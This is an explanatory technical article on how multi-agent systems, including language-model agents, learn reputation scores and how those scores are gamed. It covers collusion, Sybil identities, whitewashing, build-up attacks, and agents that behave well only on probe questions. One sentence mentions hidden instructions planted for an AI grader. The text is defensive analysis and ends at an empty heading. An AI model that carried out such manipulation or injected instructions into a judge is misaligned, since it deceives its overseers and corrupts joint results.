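# Learned reputation for agents in multi-agent systems: how it is estimated, how it is gamed, and how it compares with fixed trust rules

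## What an agent's reputation is and three ways to set it

In computer science, an agent is a program that acts or answers with some independence. Many agents now run on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. In a multi-agent system, several agents work together to answer a question, trade or divide up work. Agents differ in ability, and some may serve an owner who wants the joint result to go wrong, so the system has to decide how much weight to give each one. A reputation score is a number that the system learns from an agent's past behaviour and uses to set that weight. Auction sites such as eBay introduced such scores for human buyers and sellers, and some of the mathematics now used for agents comes from work on those markets.

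Suppose a system asks five agents to find the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9. Completing the square gives (x − 3)² + (y + 1)² = 19, so the centre is (3, −1). Two sound agents give this answer. The other three, through weakness or malice, answer (3, 1). *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this problem with ten agents to show how a weighted vote can go wrong. The system has to return one answer, and there are three ways to set the five agents' weights in the vote.

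### Fixed rules, oracle labels and learned scores

A fixed trust rule is a set of weights that a designer chooses by hand and that does not change with the agents' behaviour. The most common rule gives each agent one vote, and here it returns the wrong centre by three to two. A designer could instead give double weight to agents from a favoured supplier, but the result would then depend on whether the designer guessed well. One advantage of fixed rules is that no agent can raise its own weight by behaving strategically.

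Oracle labels come from outside the system and give either the true answer to the question or the true reliability of each agent. With reliability labels, the system would give the three unsound agents no weight and return (3, −1). The vote would be unnecessary if the system already had the true answer, so oracle labels are mostly used as a benchmark in experiments or become available only afterwards, when the system can still use them to judge the agents.

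The remaining option is to learn the weights. Suppose each sound agent got eight of its last ten questions right and each unsound agent got two right. A standard formula, worked through below, turns those records into scores of 0.75 and 0.25. The scores for the right answer then add up to 1.5 and those for the wrong one to 0.75, so the system returns what the oracle would have returned, although nobody knew the answer in advance.

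Zhang and colleagues compared learned scores of this kind with equal votes. They had ten agents, three of them malicious in the attacked runs, answer 100 competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark and 100 programming tasks from HumanEval Pro. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved under each method.

| Method | MATH, no attack | MATH, attacked | HumanEval Pro, no attack | HumanEval Pro, attacked |
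|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, all ten agents | 59.25 | 43.75 | 79.50 | 51.75 |
| Equal votes, seven agents at random | 56.25 | 43.48 | 78.75 | 56.13 |
| Learned scores, seven best agents | 55.25 | 54.37 | 76.75 | 73.87 |

Without an attacker, the learned scores did worse than equal votes by 4 points on MATH and 2.75 on HumanEval Pro. Under attack, they did better by about 11 and 22 points. The learned method let only the seven highest-scoring agents vote, and the middle row helps explain the loss without an attacker, since on MATH most of it appears as soon as three agents are dropped, whichever three they are. Whether learned scores are better than equal votes therefore depends a good deal on how often attackers are present. The comparison included no run with oracle weights, so it doesn't show how much better a perfect judgement of the agents would have done.

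### Reputation, trust and contribution

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand tasks to one another, distinguishes reputation from trust. It defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that the delegator, the party handing over the task, sets for each case. An agent's record may be good enough for translating a menu but not for moving money. Two delegators can also read the same record and reasonably reach opposite decisions.

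*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "trust" differently, for the private score that each agent keeps on each of the others. Its experiment is good evidence that the score is separate from the decision to act on it, so even an accurate score may be useless unless it leads to a sensible decision. Five language-model agents negotiated a series of deals while one of them secretly aimed to make every negotiation fail. In one version of the game, agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast reached a deal 45.5% of the time without scores and 35.5% of the time with scores but no advice on using them. When the researchers replayed the same scores to agents with explicit instructions on how to use them in proposals and votes, the rate rose to 66%. With another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructions made no detectable difference.

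Reputation also differs from contribution, because it lasts from one task to the next, whereas a contribution score estimates how much an agent added to a single joint result. For example, an agent with a poor record may supply the step that solves a problem while an agent with an excellent record copies its neighbour's answer. *DART* (2026), a design for teams of language-model agents that stores its records on a blockchain, separates the two time scales. It rates performance on the task just finished, then uses that rating to update a long-term reputation that guides the allocation of later tasks.

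The hard part is getting the short-term rating. Zhang and colleagues point out that when agents debate and the system merges their views, only the merged answer is visible, so nobody observes what each agent contributed. Methods for dividing the credit exist, such as Shapley values from game theory, but any error in the division passes into the reputation and stays there.

### Where the evidence comes from

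A learned score is computed from a signal, which is the evidence that counts for or against an agent. Anyone who can influence the signal can change the score.

The most reliable signal is a checked outcome, such as a program that passes its tests. But an agent can still inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, as Tomašev and colleagues note. The check may also accept work that doesn't fully meet the task's requirements, which gives whoever writes the tests influence over the score. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe a programming task that involves checking whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A program that uses "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" can still pass the published example, since it fails only when two numbers differ by exactly the threshold.

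Probe questions are questions whose answers the system's owner already knows. The owner controls this signal almost completely, but answering probes takes work and produces answers that nobody needs. However, an agent that can tell a probe from a real question can behave well only on the probes.

Where no check exists, a model can act as a judge and grade the agents' work. The learned scores in the table above used a small language model that estimated whether each answer was correct. Whoever trains the judge can influence its grades, and so can the agents, because the judge reads what they write. One threat that Tomašev and colleagues list is work containing hidden instructions for the AI critic that will grade it.

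With peer ratings, an agent's reputation depends on what other agents report, so friends can inflate each other's scores. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) describes an early case on eBay, in which three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales. The buyer grew suspicious just before paying. Software makes this kind of fraud easier because one party can create many identities and have them rate one another, in what is called a Sybil attack. One defence is to give an agent's own experience more weight than reports from others. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) combines the two so that reports can adjust an agent's first-hand evidence about a peer but cannot overwhelm it.

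Many customers leave no feedback, and Jøsang and Ismail add that negative feedback is especially hard to obtain. Customers can also lie for gain. Tomašev and colleagues describe a delegator who gives a competitor's agent a valid task and then falsely reports a failure in order to drive the agent out of the market.

Agreement with the other agents is the easiest signal to collect, because it requires neither outside answers to check against nor raters. Whichever group supplies the most answers determines it. In the circle problem, it would reward the three unsound agents and mark down the two sound ones, and it would do so again on every question where the three gave the same answer. Zhang and colleagues limit the damage by counting all agents that run on the same underlying model as a single source of evidence. This works as long as the operator knows which agents share a model, which Zhang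 and colleagues assume a registry would record.

### The beta reputation score

Jøsang and Ismail also supplied the simplest widely used way of turning a signal into a score. Suppose an agent produces a good outcome with some unknown probability *p*, and that before any evidence every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *a* good outcomes and *b* bad ones, Bayes' rule makes the plausibility of each value proportional to *p*^*a* (1 − *p*)^*b*. This curve is a beta distribution, and its mean is the score:

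score = (*a* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 2)

Eight good outcomes and two bad ones give 9/12, or 0.75. A newcomer with no outcomes gets 1/2. The formula in effect starts every agent with one success and one failure, so a single good outcome raises a newcomer's score only to 2/3. A half-satisfactory job can add 0.5 to each count, and a large transaction can add more than a small one, which makes it harder to earn a high score through trivial sales.

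The score does not reflect how much evidence it is based on. An agent with fifty good and fifty bad outcomes scores 0.5, the same as the newcomer, but the standard deviation of the underlying distribution is about 0.05 for that agent and 0.29 for the newcomer. A system that stores only the mean therefore cannot distinguish an agent with a long, mixed record from one with no record.

The starting score given to newcomers matters because agents with low scores can drop them and return under new names, which is known as whitewashing. If the three unsound agents in the circle problem do this, each goes from 0.25 to 0.5, and their total of 1.5 ties with that of the two sound agents at 0.75 each. A lower starting score would remove the incentive, but it would also shut out honest newcomers. Jøsang and Ismail assume that some form of authentication stops agents from changing identity, and do not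 try to solve this problem.

An agent's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. To give old evidence less weight, the system can multiply both counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new outcome. The order of outcomes then matters. With a factor of 0.9, eight good outcomes followed by two bad ones give a score of 0.66, while the reverse order gives 0.79. Without forgetting, both histories give 0.75.

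The effect is much larger for an agent with a long record. If an agent has a hundred good outcomes in a row and then fails every time, its score without forgetting stays at or above 0.5 through a hundred failures. With a factor of 0.9, it drops below 0.5 at the seventh. However, forgetting also makes scores less extreme. Sarker and colleagues use a factor of 0.9 and let each negotiation add at most one unit of evidence, so the total evidence about an agent never reaches 10 and its score stays between 1/12 and 11/12, however consistently it behaves. At a factor of zero, where only the last outcome counts, the score can never exceed 2/3. In their version, old evidence also fades during rounds that bring no new evidence. This allows a slow form of whitewashing, in which an agent with a low score drifts back towards 0.5 by doing nothing.

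In the main setting of the negotiation experiment, language-model agents counted good and bad conduct from the public transcript, and a program used this simple formula to compute the scores. Honest agents ranked the saboteur below everyone else in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments. The gap between the scores was modest because the agents reported far less negative evidence about the saboteur than positive evidence about the others. Honest parties' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, while the saboteur's stayed between 0.42 and 0.51. Scores like these are good enough to pick out the worst agent in a group, but they are less safe as voting weights. At the unfavourable ends of those ranges, three saboteurs (0.51 each) would outvote two honest agents (0.75 each) by 1.53 to 1.50.

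### What a score decides

The oldest use of a learned score is to weight agents' answers. The classic example is the weighted majority algorithm, which cuts an agent's weight after each mistake. A second use is to choose which agent gets a task, as *DART* does. An agent that receives no tasks produces no new evidence, so an unlucky start can exclude it permanently unless the system discounts old evidence or sometimes gives it a task despite its low score.

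Scores can also govern permissions. In the scheme proposed by Tomašev and colleagues, an agent with a score above some threshold could earn standing access for routine work that is easy to undo. Agents with low scores would face caps on the value of their transactions and mandatory oversight, and a sudden fall in an agent's score would cancel its access at once. In healthcare or critical infrastructure, a high score would not be enough. Access would last only as long as the task and could require a human's approval, which adds a fixed rule on top of the learned score. The scheme is an untested design, but its caution seems right, because a permission granted in error has no check comparable to the other voters who can correct for one overweighted answer. That makes permissions the natural target for a build-up attack, in which an agent behaves well to earn trust and then abuses it.

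Four questions apply to any learned reputation system. What signal does the score come from? How does each new piece of evidence change the score? Who can influence the signal, and what resources would they need? How well would a fixed trust rule or oracle labels have done on the same tasks?

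## Learning whom to believe with and without the right answers

When someone reveals the right answer after the agents answer, a simple rule for weighting the agents has a performance guarantee that holds however they behave. Most systems get the right answer late, rarely or never, so they must infer which agents are reliable from the pattern of agreement among them. This can work almost as well when the agents make honest mistakes, but can fail completely when they collude.

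### Weighted majority

Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, considered a system that has reason to think one of its agents is good but doesn't know which. Blum, in *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning*, gives the simplest form of their method:

1. Give every agent a weight of 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and return the answer with the largest total.
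3. When the right answer arrives, halve the weight of every agent that got it wrong, and go on to the next question.

Let *n* be the number of agents, *m* the number of mistakes the best agent has made so far, and *M* the number the system has made. Then

*M* ≤ 2.41 (*m* + log₂ *n*)

The proof follows the total weight *W*, which starts at *n*. When the system returns a wrong answer, the right answer had at most as much weight as the wrong one, so agents with at least half of *W* were wrong. Halving their weights removes at least a quarter of *W*, so after *M* mistakes *W* is at most *n*(3/4)^*M*. *W* also cannot be smaller than the best agent's weight, which is (1/2)^*m*. So (1/2)^*m* ≤ *n*(3/4)^*M*, and taking logarithms gives *M* ≤ (*m* + log₂ *n*) / log₂(4/3), where 1/log₂(4/3) is about 2.41.

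With five agents, the best of which makes ten mistakes, the bound is 2.41 × (10 + 2.32), or about 30 mistakes, regardless of the number of questions.

The proof doesn't depend on chance, so the bound would hold even if an adversary chose the questions, controlled the other four agents and coordinated their answers. However, the bound only compares the system with the best agent. If every agent is poor, the system may be poor too. A bound of 30 mistakes also guarantees nothing over 30 questions.

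Extra identities raise the bound slowly, because it depends on *n* only through its logarithm. If an attacker filled the pool with a million agents, the bound in the example would rise from about 30 to about 72. This assumes that all the agents are present at the start. If agents can join later with a weight of 1, the total weight can go up again and the proof fails. An honest agent with ten mistakes has a weight of 1/1024, so a newcomer's vote would count about a thousand times as much, which makes whitewashing very effective against this rule.

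The penalty factor need not be one half. A gentler penalty brings the multiplier on *m* down from 2.41 towards 2, but the system then takes longer to find the good agent. If the best of five agents makes ten mistakes, multiplying by 0.9 instead of 0.5 worsens the bound from 30 to 52. If it makes a thousand, the bound improves from 2,415 to about 2,085. A factor of zero expels an agent at its first mistake, which works very well if some agent is perfect but eventually leaves no agents if all of them make mistakes.

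No deterministic rule can get the multiplier below 2. Suppose one agent always answers yes, another always answers no, and an adversary makes the truth the opposite of the system's answer. The system is wrong every time, while one of the two agents is wrong at most half the time. Blum shows that if the system instead picks an agent at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and returns that agent's answer, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39*m* + 2 ln *n*, or about 17 in the example. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) showed that the best randomised rule's expected number of mistakes is half the classic near-optimal bound for deterministic rules, apart from negligible terms.

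Littlestone and Warmuth also considered the case where the best agent changes over time. Their variant stops cutting an agent's weight once it has fallen below a set share of the total, so an agent that was bad early on can recover quickly. The mistake bound then grows by an amount proportional to log *n* each time the best agent changes. The forgetting factor in a beta reputation score serves the same purpose.

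All these results require someone to reveal the correct answer after each question. An operator can do that for probe questions, but rarely for real work.

### Estimating the answers and the agents together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often observers made errors in patients' medical records when the true facts were not available. With the true facts, it would be easy to count each observer's errors, and with the error rates, it would be easy to estimate the true facts. Their method starts with a guess at one and then alternates between estimating each from the other, a procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM).

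In the full method, each agent has a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix, which gives the chance of each response for each possible true answer. This can capture an agent that rarely misses a "yes" but often reports one wrongly. A simpler version gives each agent a single reliability π, the probability that it reports the true answer, and assumes that its errors fall evenly over the other candidates. The steps are then:

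1. Start from a guess, for example that every agent has a reliability of 0.6, or that the majority answer is always right.
2. For each question, compute the probability that each candidate answer is true. Multiply together π for every agent that gave the candidate and (1 − π)/*k* for every agent that didn't, where *k* is the number of other candidates. Then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
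3. Set each agent's reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The second step amounts to a weighted vote in which each agent's weight is ln(π*k*/(1 − π)). With two candidates, an agent with a reliability of 0.8 has a weight of 1.39 and one with 0.6 has a weight of 0.41, so one agent at 0.8 outvotes three at 0.6. An agent at 0.5 has no weight, and one at 0.2 has a weight of −1.39, so its vote counts as evidence against the answer it gives.

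The method relies on the agents' errors being independent once the true answer is fixed, which is not the case when agents collude. Agents that err independently seldom give the same wrong answer, so if two of them often agree, they are probably both right. An agent that often disagrees with both is probably wrong.

### Three colluders and two honest agents

Suppose that on every question two of five agents give the right answer and the other three collude on the same wrong one. Weighted majority starts by giving every agent a weight of 1, so the wrong answer wins the first question by 3 to 2. Once the right answer is revealed, the algorithm halves the colluders' weights, and their total falls to 1.5 against 2 for the honest pair. The system then gets the second question and every later one right. Even with 98 colluders, six revealed answers would be enough for the two honest agents to outweigh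 them.

Dawid–Skene uses the same votes but no answers. If it starts from the majority vote, it treats the colluders' answers as true, so it gives each colluder a reliability of 1 and each honest agent a reliability of 0. The next round keeps these estimates, because the two honest agents' votes now count as evidence for whatever they vote against. A more neutral start gives the same result. In the table, Dawid–Skene starts with every agent at 0.6. A step is one revealed answer for weighted majority and one round of EM for Dawid–Skene.

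| Step | Weighted majority: three colluders, total weight | Weighted majority: honest pair, total weight | Dawid–Skene: reliability of each colluder | Dawid–Skene: reliability of each honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

More questions would not help. With two candidate answers, the votes fit the theory that the colluders are always right exactly as well as the theory that they are always wrong, so the starting guess decides between them. With four options per question, the votes favour the colluders. If the colluders are right, both honest agents must have picked the particular wrong option they gave, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. If the honest agents are right, all three colluders must have picked the particular wrong option they gave, which has a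 probability of 1/27. Each question therefore favours the colluders by three to one, and ten questions favour them by about 59,000 to one.

Whether a known answer settles the matter depends on how the system uses it. Suppose the operator knows the answer to one question in ten. If the system fixes that answer and starts the other nine from the majority, the colluders begin with a reliability of 0.9 and the honest agents with 0.1, and EM keeps them there. If it instead sets the starting reliabilities from the known question alone, the honest pair begins near 1 and EM keeps it there. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) took the second approach, using 400 human-checked labels to set the starting values for two language models that classified code comments. This makes sense with only two raters, because their rate of agreement is the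 same for both and can't be used to tell which is better.

### Language models without labels

The method does much better when agents are mistaken rather than malicious, as real language models usually are. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) applied the single-reliability version to nine small models of up to 3 billion parameters in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*. The models answered 1,560 questions, mostly multiple-choice, on school and professional subjects, science, common sense and arithmetic. The researchers estimated the reliabilities from half of the questions without using the correct answers, then tested the weighted vote on the other half. For comparison, they ran the same vote with the same kind of weights, measured from the correct answers.

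They also varied how many answers each model gave. In one version, each model answered once. In the other, it answered eight times, and its vote was split according to how often it gave each answer. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Evidence from each model | Equal weights | Weights learned without labels | Weights from true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.0 | 72.3 | 73.0 |
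| Eight sampled answers | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |

Learned weights beat equal votes by 9.3 points in the first row and 5.5 in the second. Learning the weights from true labels gave no measurable further gain. In the second row, the label-free weights scored 0.6 points higher than the weights learned from labels, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +2.0 after Rozza and colleagues accounted for refitting uncertainty. Most of the gain over equal votes came from questions where some model had the right answer but that answer wasn't the clear favourite. Majority voting got 6.2% of those questions right, and the learned weights got 55.5%.

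The best single model scored 75.0%, about two points below the full system. Most of the system's gain came from arithmetic, where a different model was strongest. A selector that chose the right answer whenever any model had given it would have reached 94.3%. Even weights computed from the correct answers therefore miss most of the possible gain, because one number per agent does not show which agent is right on a particular question.

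The models' errors were correlated. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, by 10.3 percentage points for pairs from the same family and 11.6 for pairs from different families. This weakens the defence that Zhang and colleagues use, which counts agents running on the same model as one source, because unrelated models evidently share mistakes too. The correlated errors also made the method badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 99.1% in answers that were right 76.9% of the time. The weights were still good enough to choose answers, but the probabilities were not reliable estimates of accuracy.

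The fit can also go badly wrong without an attacker. With one answer per model, Rozza and colleagues found a second solution that matched the votes better than the one they reported but answered only about 9% of questions correctly. It gave the strongest models such low reliabilities that their votes counted against their own answers. Starting every model's reliability at 0.6 avoided this solution, while starting at 0.3 always led to it. Among 84 groups of three models, treating eight sampled answers as a single piece of evidence caused a similar collapse in 58, while counting all eight caused none from the standard start.

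An operator can usually detect such a collapse without labels by checking how often the weighted vote agrees with the most popular answer. Rozza and colleagues tried a threshold of 40% agreement, which caught 54 of the 58 failures and raised two false alarms. The check would miss the collusion in the five-agent example, because the weighted vote there always agrees with the majority.

Other results depend on the pool of annotators. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports that the full Dawid–Skene method beat majority voting by six to seven points when some annotators were adversarial, and by 3.0 to 3.5 points when none were. A simpler rule, which scored annotators by their agreement with the consensus, did little better than majority voting. With three annotators, even adversarial ones got near-maximum scores, with a median of 1.9, plausibly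 because each supplied a third of the consensus used to score them. With seven annotators, the adversarial annotators' median fell to 0.4.

*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which majority voting beat Dawid–Skene among ten to twenty fairly good annotators. This is plausible, because weighting agents differently gains little when they are all good, and estimating the weights adds noise. Dawid–Skene has another limitation when models grade work on a scale, because it sorts quality into a few classes. *AGORA* (2026) proves that if the true quality varies continuously, this sorting leaves an error that no amount of data removes.

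### Agents that care about their own weight

The discussion so far has assumed that agents give their honest opinions. But if a high weight brings in customers, an agent's owner has a reason to tune it to gain weight instead. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives the example of opinion pollsters. The website FiveThirtyEight weighted pollsters partly by past accuracy and published its ratings, and a pollster with a poor rating could lose business.

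Whether an agent benefits from reporting honestly depends on how the system measures error. Suppose agents report the probability of an event, and the system multiplies each agent's weight by 1 − η × loss, where η is a small learning rate and the loss is the distance between the report and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). An agent that believes the probability is 0.49 expects a loss of 0.4998 if it reports 0.49 and 0.49 if it reports 0, so it reports 0. If a second agent with equal weight is certain that the event will happen and reports 1, the two reports average 0.5, although the agents' beliefs average about 0.75.

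Squaring the distance removes the problem in this setting. If an agent has belief *b* and reports *p*, its expected loss is *b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *b*. Statisticians call such a loss proper.

Where an application requires the plain distance, dishonesty can raise the loss considerably. With honest agents, the loss of weighted majority approaches at most twice that of the best agent over a long run. Roughgarden and Schrijvers showed that with selfish agents and the standard update, it can be at least four times that of the best agent. They designed another update that makes honest reports optimal and lowers the ratio to 2 + √2, or about 3.4. With randomisation they reached 2.62. They also proved that no natural algorithm can reach a ratio of 1 with selfish agents, although randomised weighted majority can when the agents are honest.

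Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that agents usually care about their share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight changes nobody's influence. Agents with that goal may misreport even under a proper loss. Suppose five agents have equal weights under the halving rule, four of them have voted yes, and the fifth thinks yes has a 55% chance of being right. If it votes yes too, all five weights change equally and its share stays at 20%. If it votes no, its share falls to 11% when yes is right and rises to 33% when no is right, because the other four all lose weight. By its own estimate, voting no gives it an average share of 21%, so it gains by voting against its own opinion.

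The fault lies in dividing by the total, which depends on how everybody else did. Freeman and colleagues avoid the division by updating the shares directly:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − average loss))

The average weights each agent by its share, so the new shares add up to 1 without rescaling. An agent's new share now falls linearly as its own loss rises, so the report with the lowest expected loss also gives the highest expected share. In the example, with η at 1/2, the contrary vote leads to a share of 12% or 28%. The expected share is 19.2%, which is worse than the 20% from voting honestly.

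The honest rule loses little accuracy. If each loss lies between 0 and 1, the system's total expected loss over *T* questions with *K* agents exceeds that of the best agent by at most 2√(*T* ln *K*). For five agents and a thousand questions, this is about 80, or 0.08 per question. Freeman and colleagues also tested the rule on forecasts of American football games that people had submitted to FiveThirtyEight. It did almost exactly as well as the standard multiplicative update, though another classic rule, Hedge, beat both. Because all of the rules received the same forecasts, the test measured how much accuracy the honest rule loses, but not how much strategic reports would have harmed the other rules.

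The guarantee covers agents that look one question ahead. An agent that plans further ahead can sometimes gain by misreporting, although the gain was negligible in the examples Freeman and colleagues worked out. They offered a second method that is safe against such planning. It holds a lottery on each question, with better odds for more accurate agents, and follows the agent that has won the most lotteries. This method performed worse on the football data, particularly with many agents, and they recommend the simpler rule in practice.

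Learning is harder when the system consults only one agent per question, as it does when it assigns a task, because it learns nothing about the agents it passed over. Freeman and colleagues keep the agents honest in this setting by picking one uniformly at random a small fraction of the time, which also gives unlucky agents another chance. However, the excess loss can then grow as *T*^(2/3) instead of the square root of *T*, and *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) showed that no tuning of this particular rule avoids that in the worst case.

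### Limiting what an attacker can do

The right update can keep agents honest if they want influence for its own sake, but a saboteur will give up its influence for one successful attack. Resnick and Sami designed a rule for this kind of opponent in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008). They studied websites that recommend films, books or articles, where sellers can pay for favourable ratings or create fake accounts to post them.

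The influence limiter handles ratings one at a time. Each rating changes the site's prediction of how much a particular user will like an item. When that user later rates the item, the site treats the user's rating as the right answer and calculates how much each earlier rating improved or worsened the prediction. Every rater has an allowance that starts at a small amount, *c*/*n*, rises when its ratings improve predictions, and falls when they worsen them. The site scales down each new rating so that, even if it is entirely wrong, the harm cannot exceed the rater's current allowance.

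Each identity can therefore do at most *c*/*n* of net harm, so an attacker with *n* identities can do at most *c* in total. The operator chooses *c* and *n*. These limits hold whatever the proportion of honest raters, and a rater maximizes its influence by rating honestly.

The loss falls on honest newcomers, whose first ratings hardly count. As a simplified example, suppose the site measures squared error, each prediction starts at 0.5, and an honest rater always knows the true value, which is 0 or 1. If the operator wants to limit total harm from 100 identities to 1, each rater starts with an allowance of 0.01 and can move its first prediction only from 0.5 to about 0.51. Each correct rating roughly doubles the allowance at first, and the rater has full influence after eight correct ratings. With 10,000 identities and the same limit on harm, the rater starts with an allowance of 0.0001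 and needs fifteen correct ratings to reach full influence.

So with a hundred times more fake accounts, each honest rater has reduced influence for about seven more ratings. In general, Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows with log(*n*/*c*), and that any equally robust method must lose about as much in the worst case. A system can't distinguish an informed rater from a lucky guesser until they have rated many items, so it must limit the influence of both. If an attacker can create unlimited identities, the system would have to ignore everyone, and this problem is worse when agents rate each other.

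*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a later protocol for users who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. It also limits the damage each malicious user can do, and an honest user's worst-case loss does not depend on the number of users. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can share the system.

Resnick and Sami's limit covers only a rating's effect on the current prediction, so it leaves out the harm done by an attacker who rates in order to distort later predictions. It also applies to net harm over all items, so a rater that has done a lot of good can do nearly as much harm on one item and stay within the limit.

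### When one question matters more than the rest

The second gap is much wider in methods that count mistakes. Suppose agents advise on a hundred payments, 99 of them worth $1 and one worth $10,000, and that bad advice loses the whole payment. Agent A is wrong only on the large payment, while Agent B is wrong only on ten of the small ones. Following A would have cost $10,000, and following B would have cost $10.

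Weighted majority gives A a final weight of 1/2 and B a final weight of 1/1024, so A counts 512 times as much. The beta reputation score also favors A, by 0.98 to 0.89. Both calculations are correct, but the weighted majority bound limits the number of mistakes regardless of how serious they are, and A made only one. Dawid–Skene has the same weakness because it averages an agent's reliability over questions, giving each equal importance.

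The system can fix this by basing penalties on the size of each loss instead of counting mistakes, an extension that Blum describes. If it divides each loss by the largest possible loss and multiplies weights by 1 − loss/2, A ends at 0.5 and B at 0.9995, which is the right order. Jøsang and Ismail also describe letting large transactions add more to the counts, which has a similar effect.

But the guarantee is now very weak, because it is measured in units of the largest loss. For five agents and a hundred payments, the bound of Freeman and colleagues allows the system to lose about 25 units more than the best agent. Here that is about $250,000, although the payments total only $10,099. Such a bound is useful when many questions have similar stakes, but worthless when one question accounts for nearly all of the money at stake.

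The repair also comes too late if the large payment is the last one. Until then, A has a perfect record, so every score based on that record ranks A first, whether or not the score accounts for stakes. This leaves the system open to a build-up attack.

The influence limiter would work better if the system measured each agent's effect in dollars. After 99 good answers on $1 payments, A could have earned an allowance of at most $99 on top of its starting amount, so it could do no more than about $99 of harm on the $10,000 payment. An honest agent with the same record would face the same cap, so its good advice on that payment would have little effect. To give the honest agent more influence, the operator would need evidence from decisions of similar size, or someone outside the system to check the large one.

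## Agents that rate one another: EigenTrust, DRF and RepuNet

When nobody can check an agent's work against a known outcome, other agents can rate it. Some of those ratings may be unreliable, so the system must determine whose ratings to trust before it can score anyone. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) offered a way to handle this circular problem in file-sharing networks, where members' computers, called peers, download files directly from one another and some supply fake or infected files. EigenTrust gives each peer a single score that serves as both its reputation for supplying files and the weight of its ratings.

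### From ratings to scores

Each peer scores every peer it has downloaded from by subtracting the number of bad files from the number of good ones. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that its ratings add up to 1. Without this normalisation, a malicious peer could give an accomplice an arbitrarily high rating. The drawback is that a peer that has sent only fake files gets the same rating, zero, as a stranger.

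Let *C* be the table of these ratings, with a row for each rater, and let *t* be the list of scores. EigenTrust repeats the following update until the scores stop changing:

*t* = (1 − *a*) *C*ᵀ*t* + *a p*

The term *C*ᵀ*t* adds up the ratings each peer receives, weighted by each rater's own score. The list *p* divides one unit of trust among the pre-trusted peers, which the designers trust from the outset. The constant *a*, between 0 and 1, is the share of all trust that comes directly from this list. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

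Suppose there are four peers. A and B are honest, while X and Y send fake files. A's count is 8 for B and 2 for X, because X once sent it two real files. B rates only A, and X and Y rate only each other. After normalisation, A gives 0.8 of its trust to B and 0.2 to X, and each of the others gives all of its trust to one peer. If *a* is 0.2 and A is the only pre-trusted peer, the update becomes:

- A's score = 0.8 × B's score + 0.2
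- B's score = 0.8 × 0.8 × A's score
- X's score = 0.8 × (0.2 × A's score + Y's score)
- Y's score = 0.8 × X's score

All the trust starts on A. After the first round, A has 0.20, B has 0.64, X has 0.16 and Y has 0. The scores eventually settle at the values in the middle column of the table. The other columns use the same ratings with a different list.

| Peer | No list (*a* = 0) | A pre-trusted | X pre-trusted |
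|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| B (honest) | 0 | 0.26 | 0 |
| X (colluder) | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Y (colluder) | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.44 |

Without a list, A passes a fifth of its trust to X in every round because of just two real files. X and Y never pass any back, so the colluders end up with all the trust. The list is a fixed trust rule inside a learned score, and in this example it decides which pair ends up with more trust. The honest pair stays ahead if A is on the list, but ends up with no trust if X is there instead.

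Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted peers essential and warn that the algorithm is compromised if one of them belongs to a malicious group. They suggest having very few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, and leave better ways of choosing them to later research.

A larger *a* weakens collusion. If a group gives all its trust to its own members and none of them is on the list, its total score is (1 − *a*)/*a* times the trust that outsiders give it. In the example, A gives X 0.2 × 0.41, or 0.082, and the pair's total is four times that, or 0.33. Raising *a* to 0.5 cuts the total to 0.125. But it also makes the ratings count for less, and A's score rises to 0.625, mostly because A is on the list.

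In *Accurate Colluding Agents Detection by Reputation Measures*, Marcianò objects that EigenTrust flattens the scores of honest agents too. His alternative marks a pair of agents as "pre-untrusted" if they rate each other highly while almost everyone else rates them poorly. In his example of twelve agents, it marks two such pairs. It does not mark three honest agents who also rate one another highly, because the rest of the community trusts them. But because the test depends on mutual praise, three or more colluders could avoid it by forming a ring in which each praises only the next, as Kamvar and colleagues simulated.

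### What the simulations found

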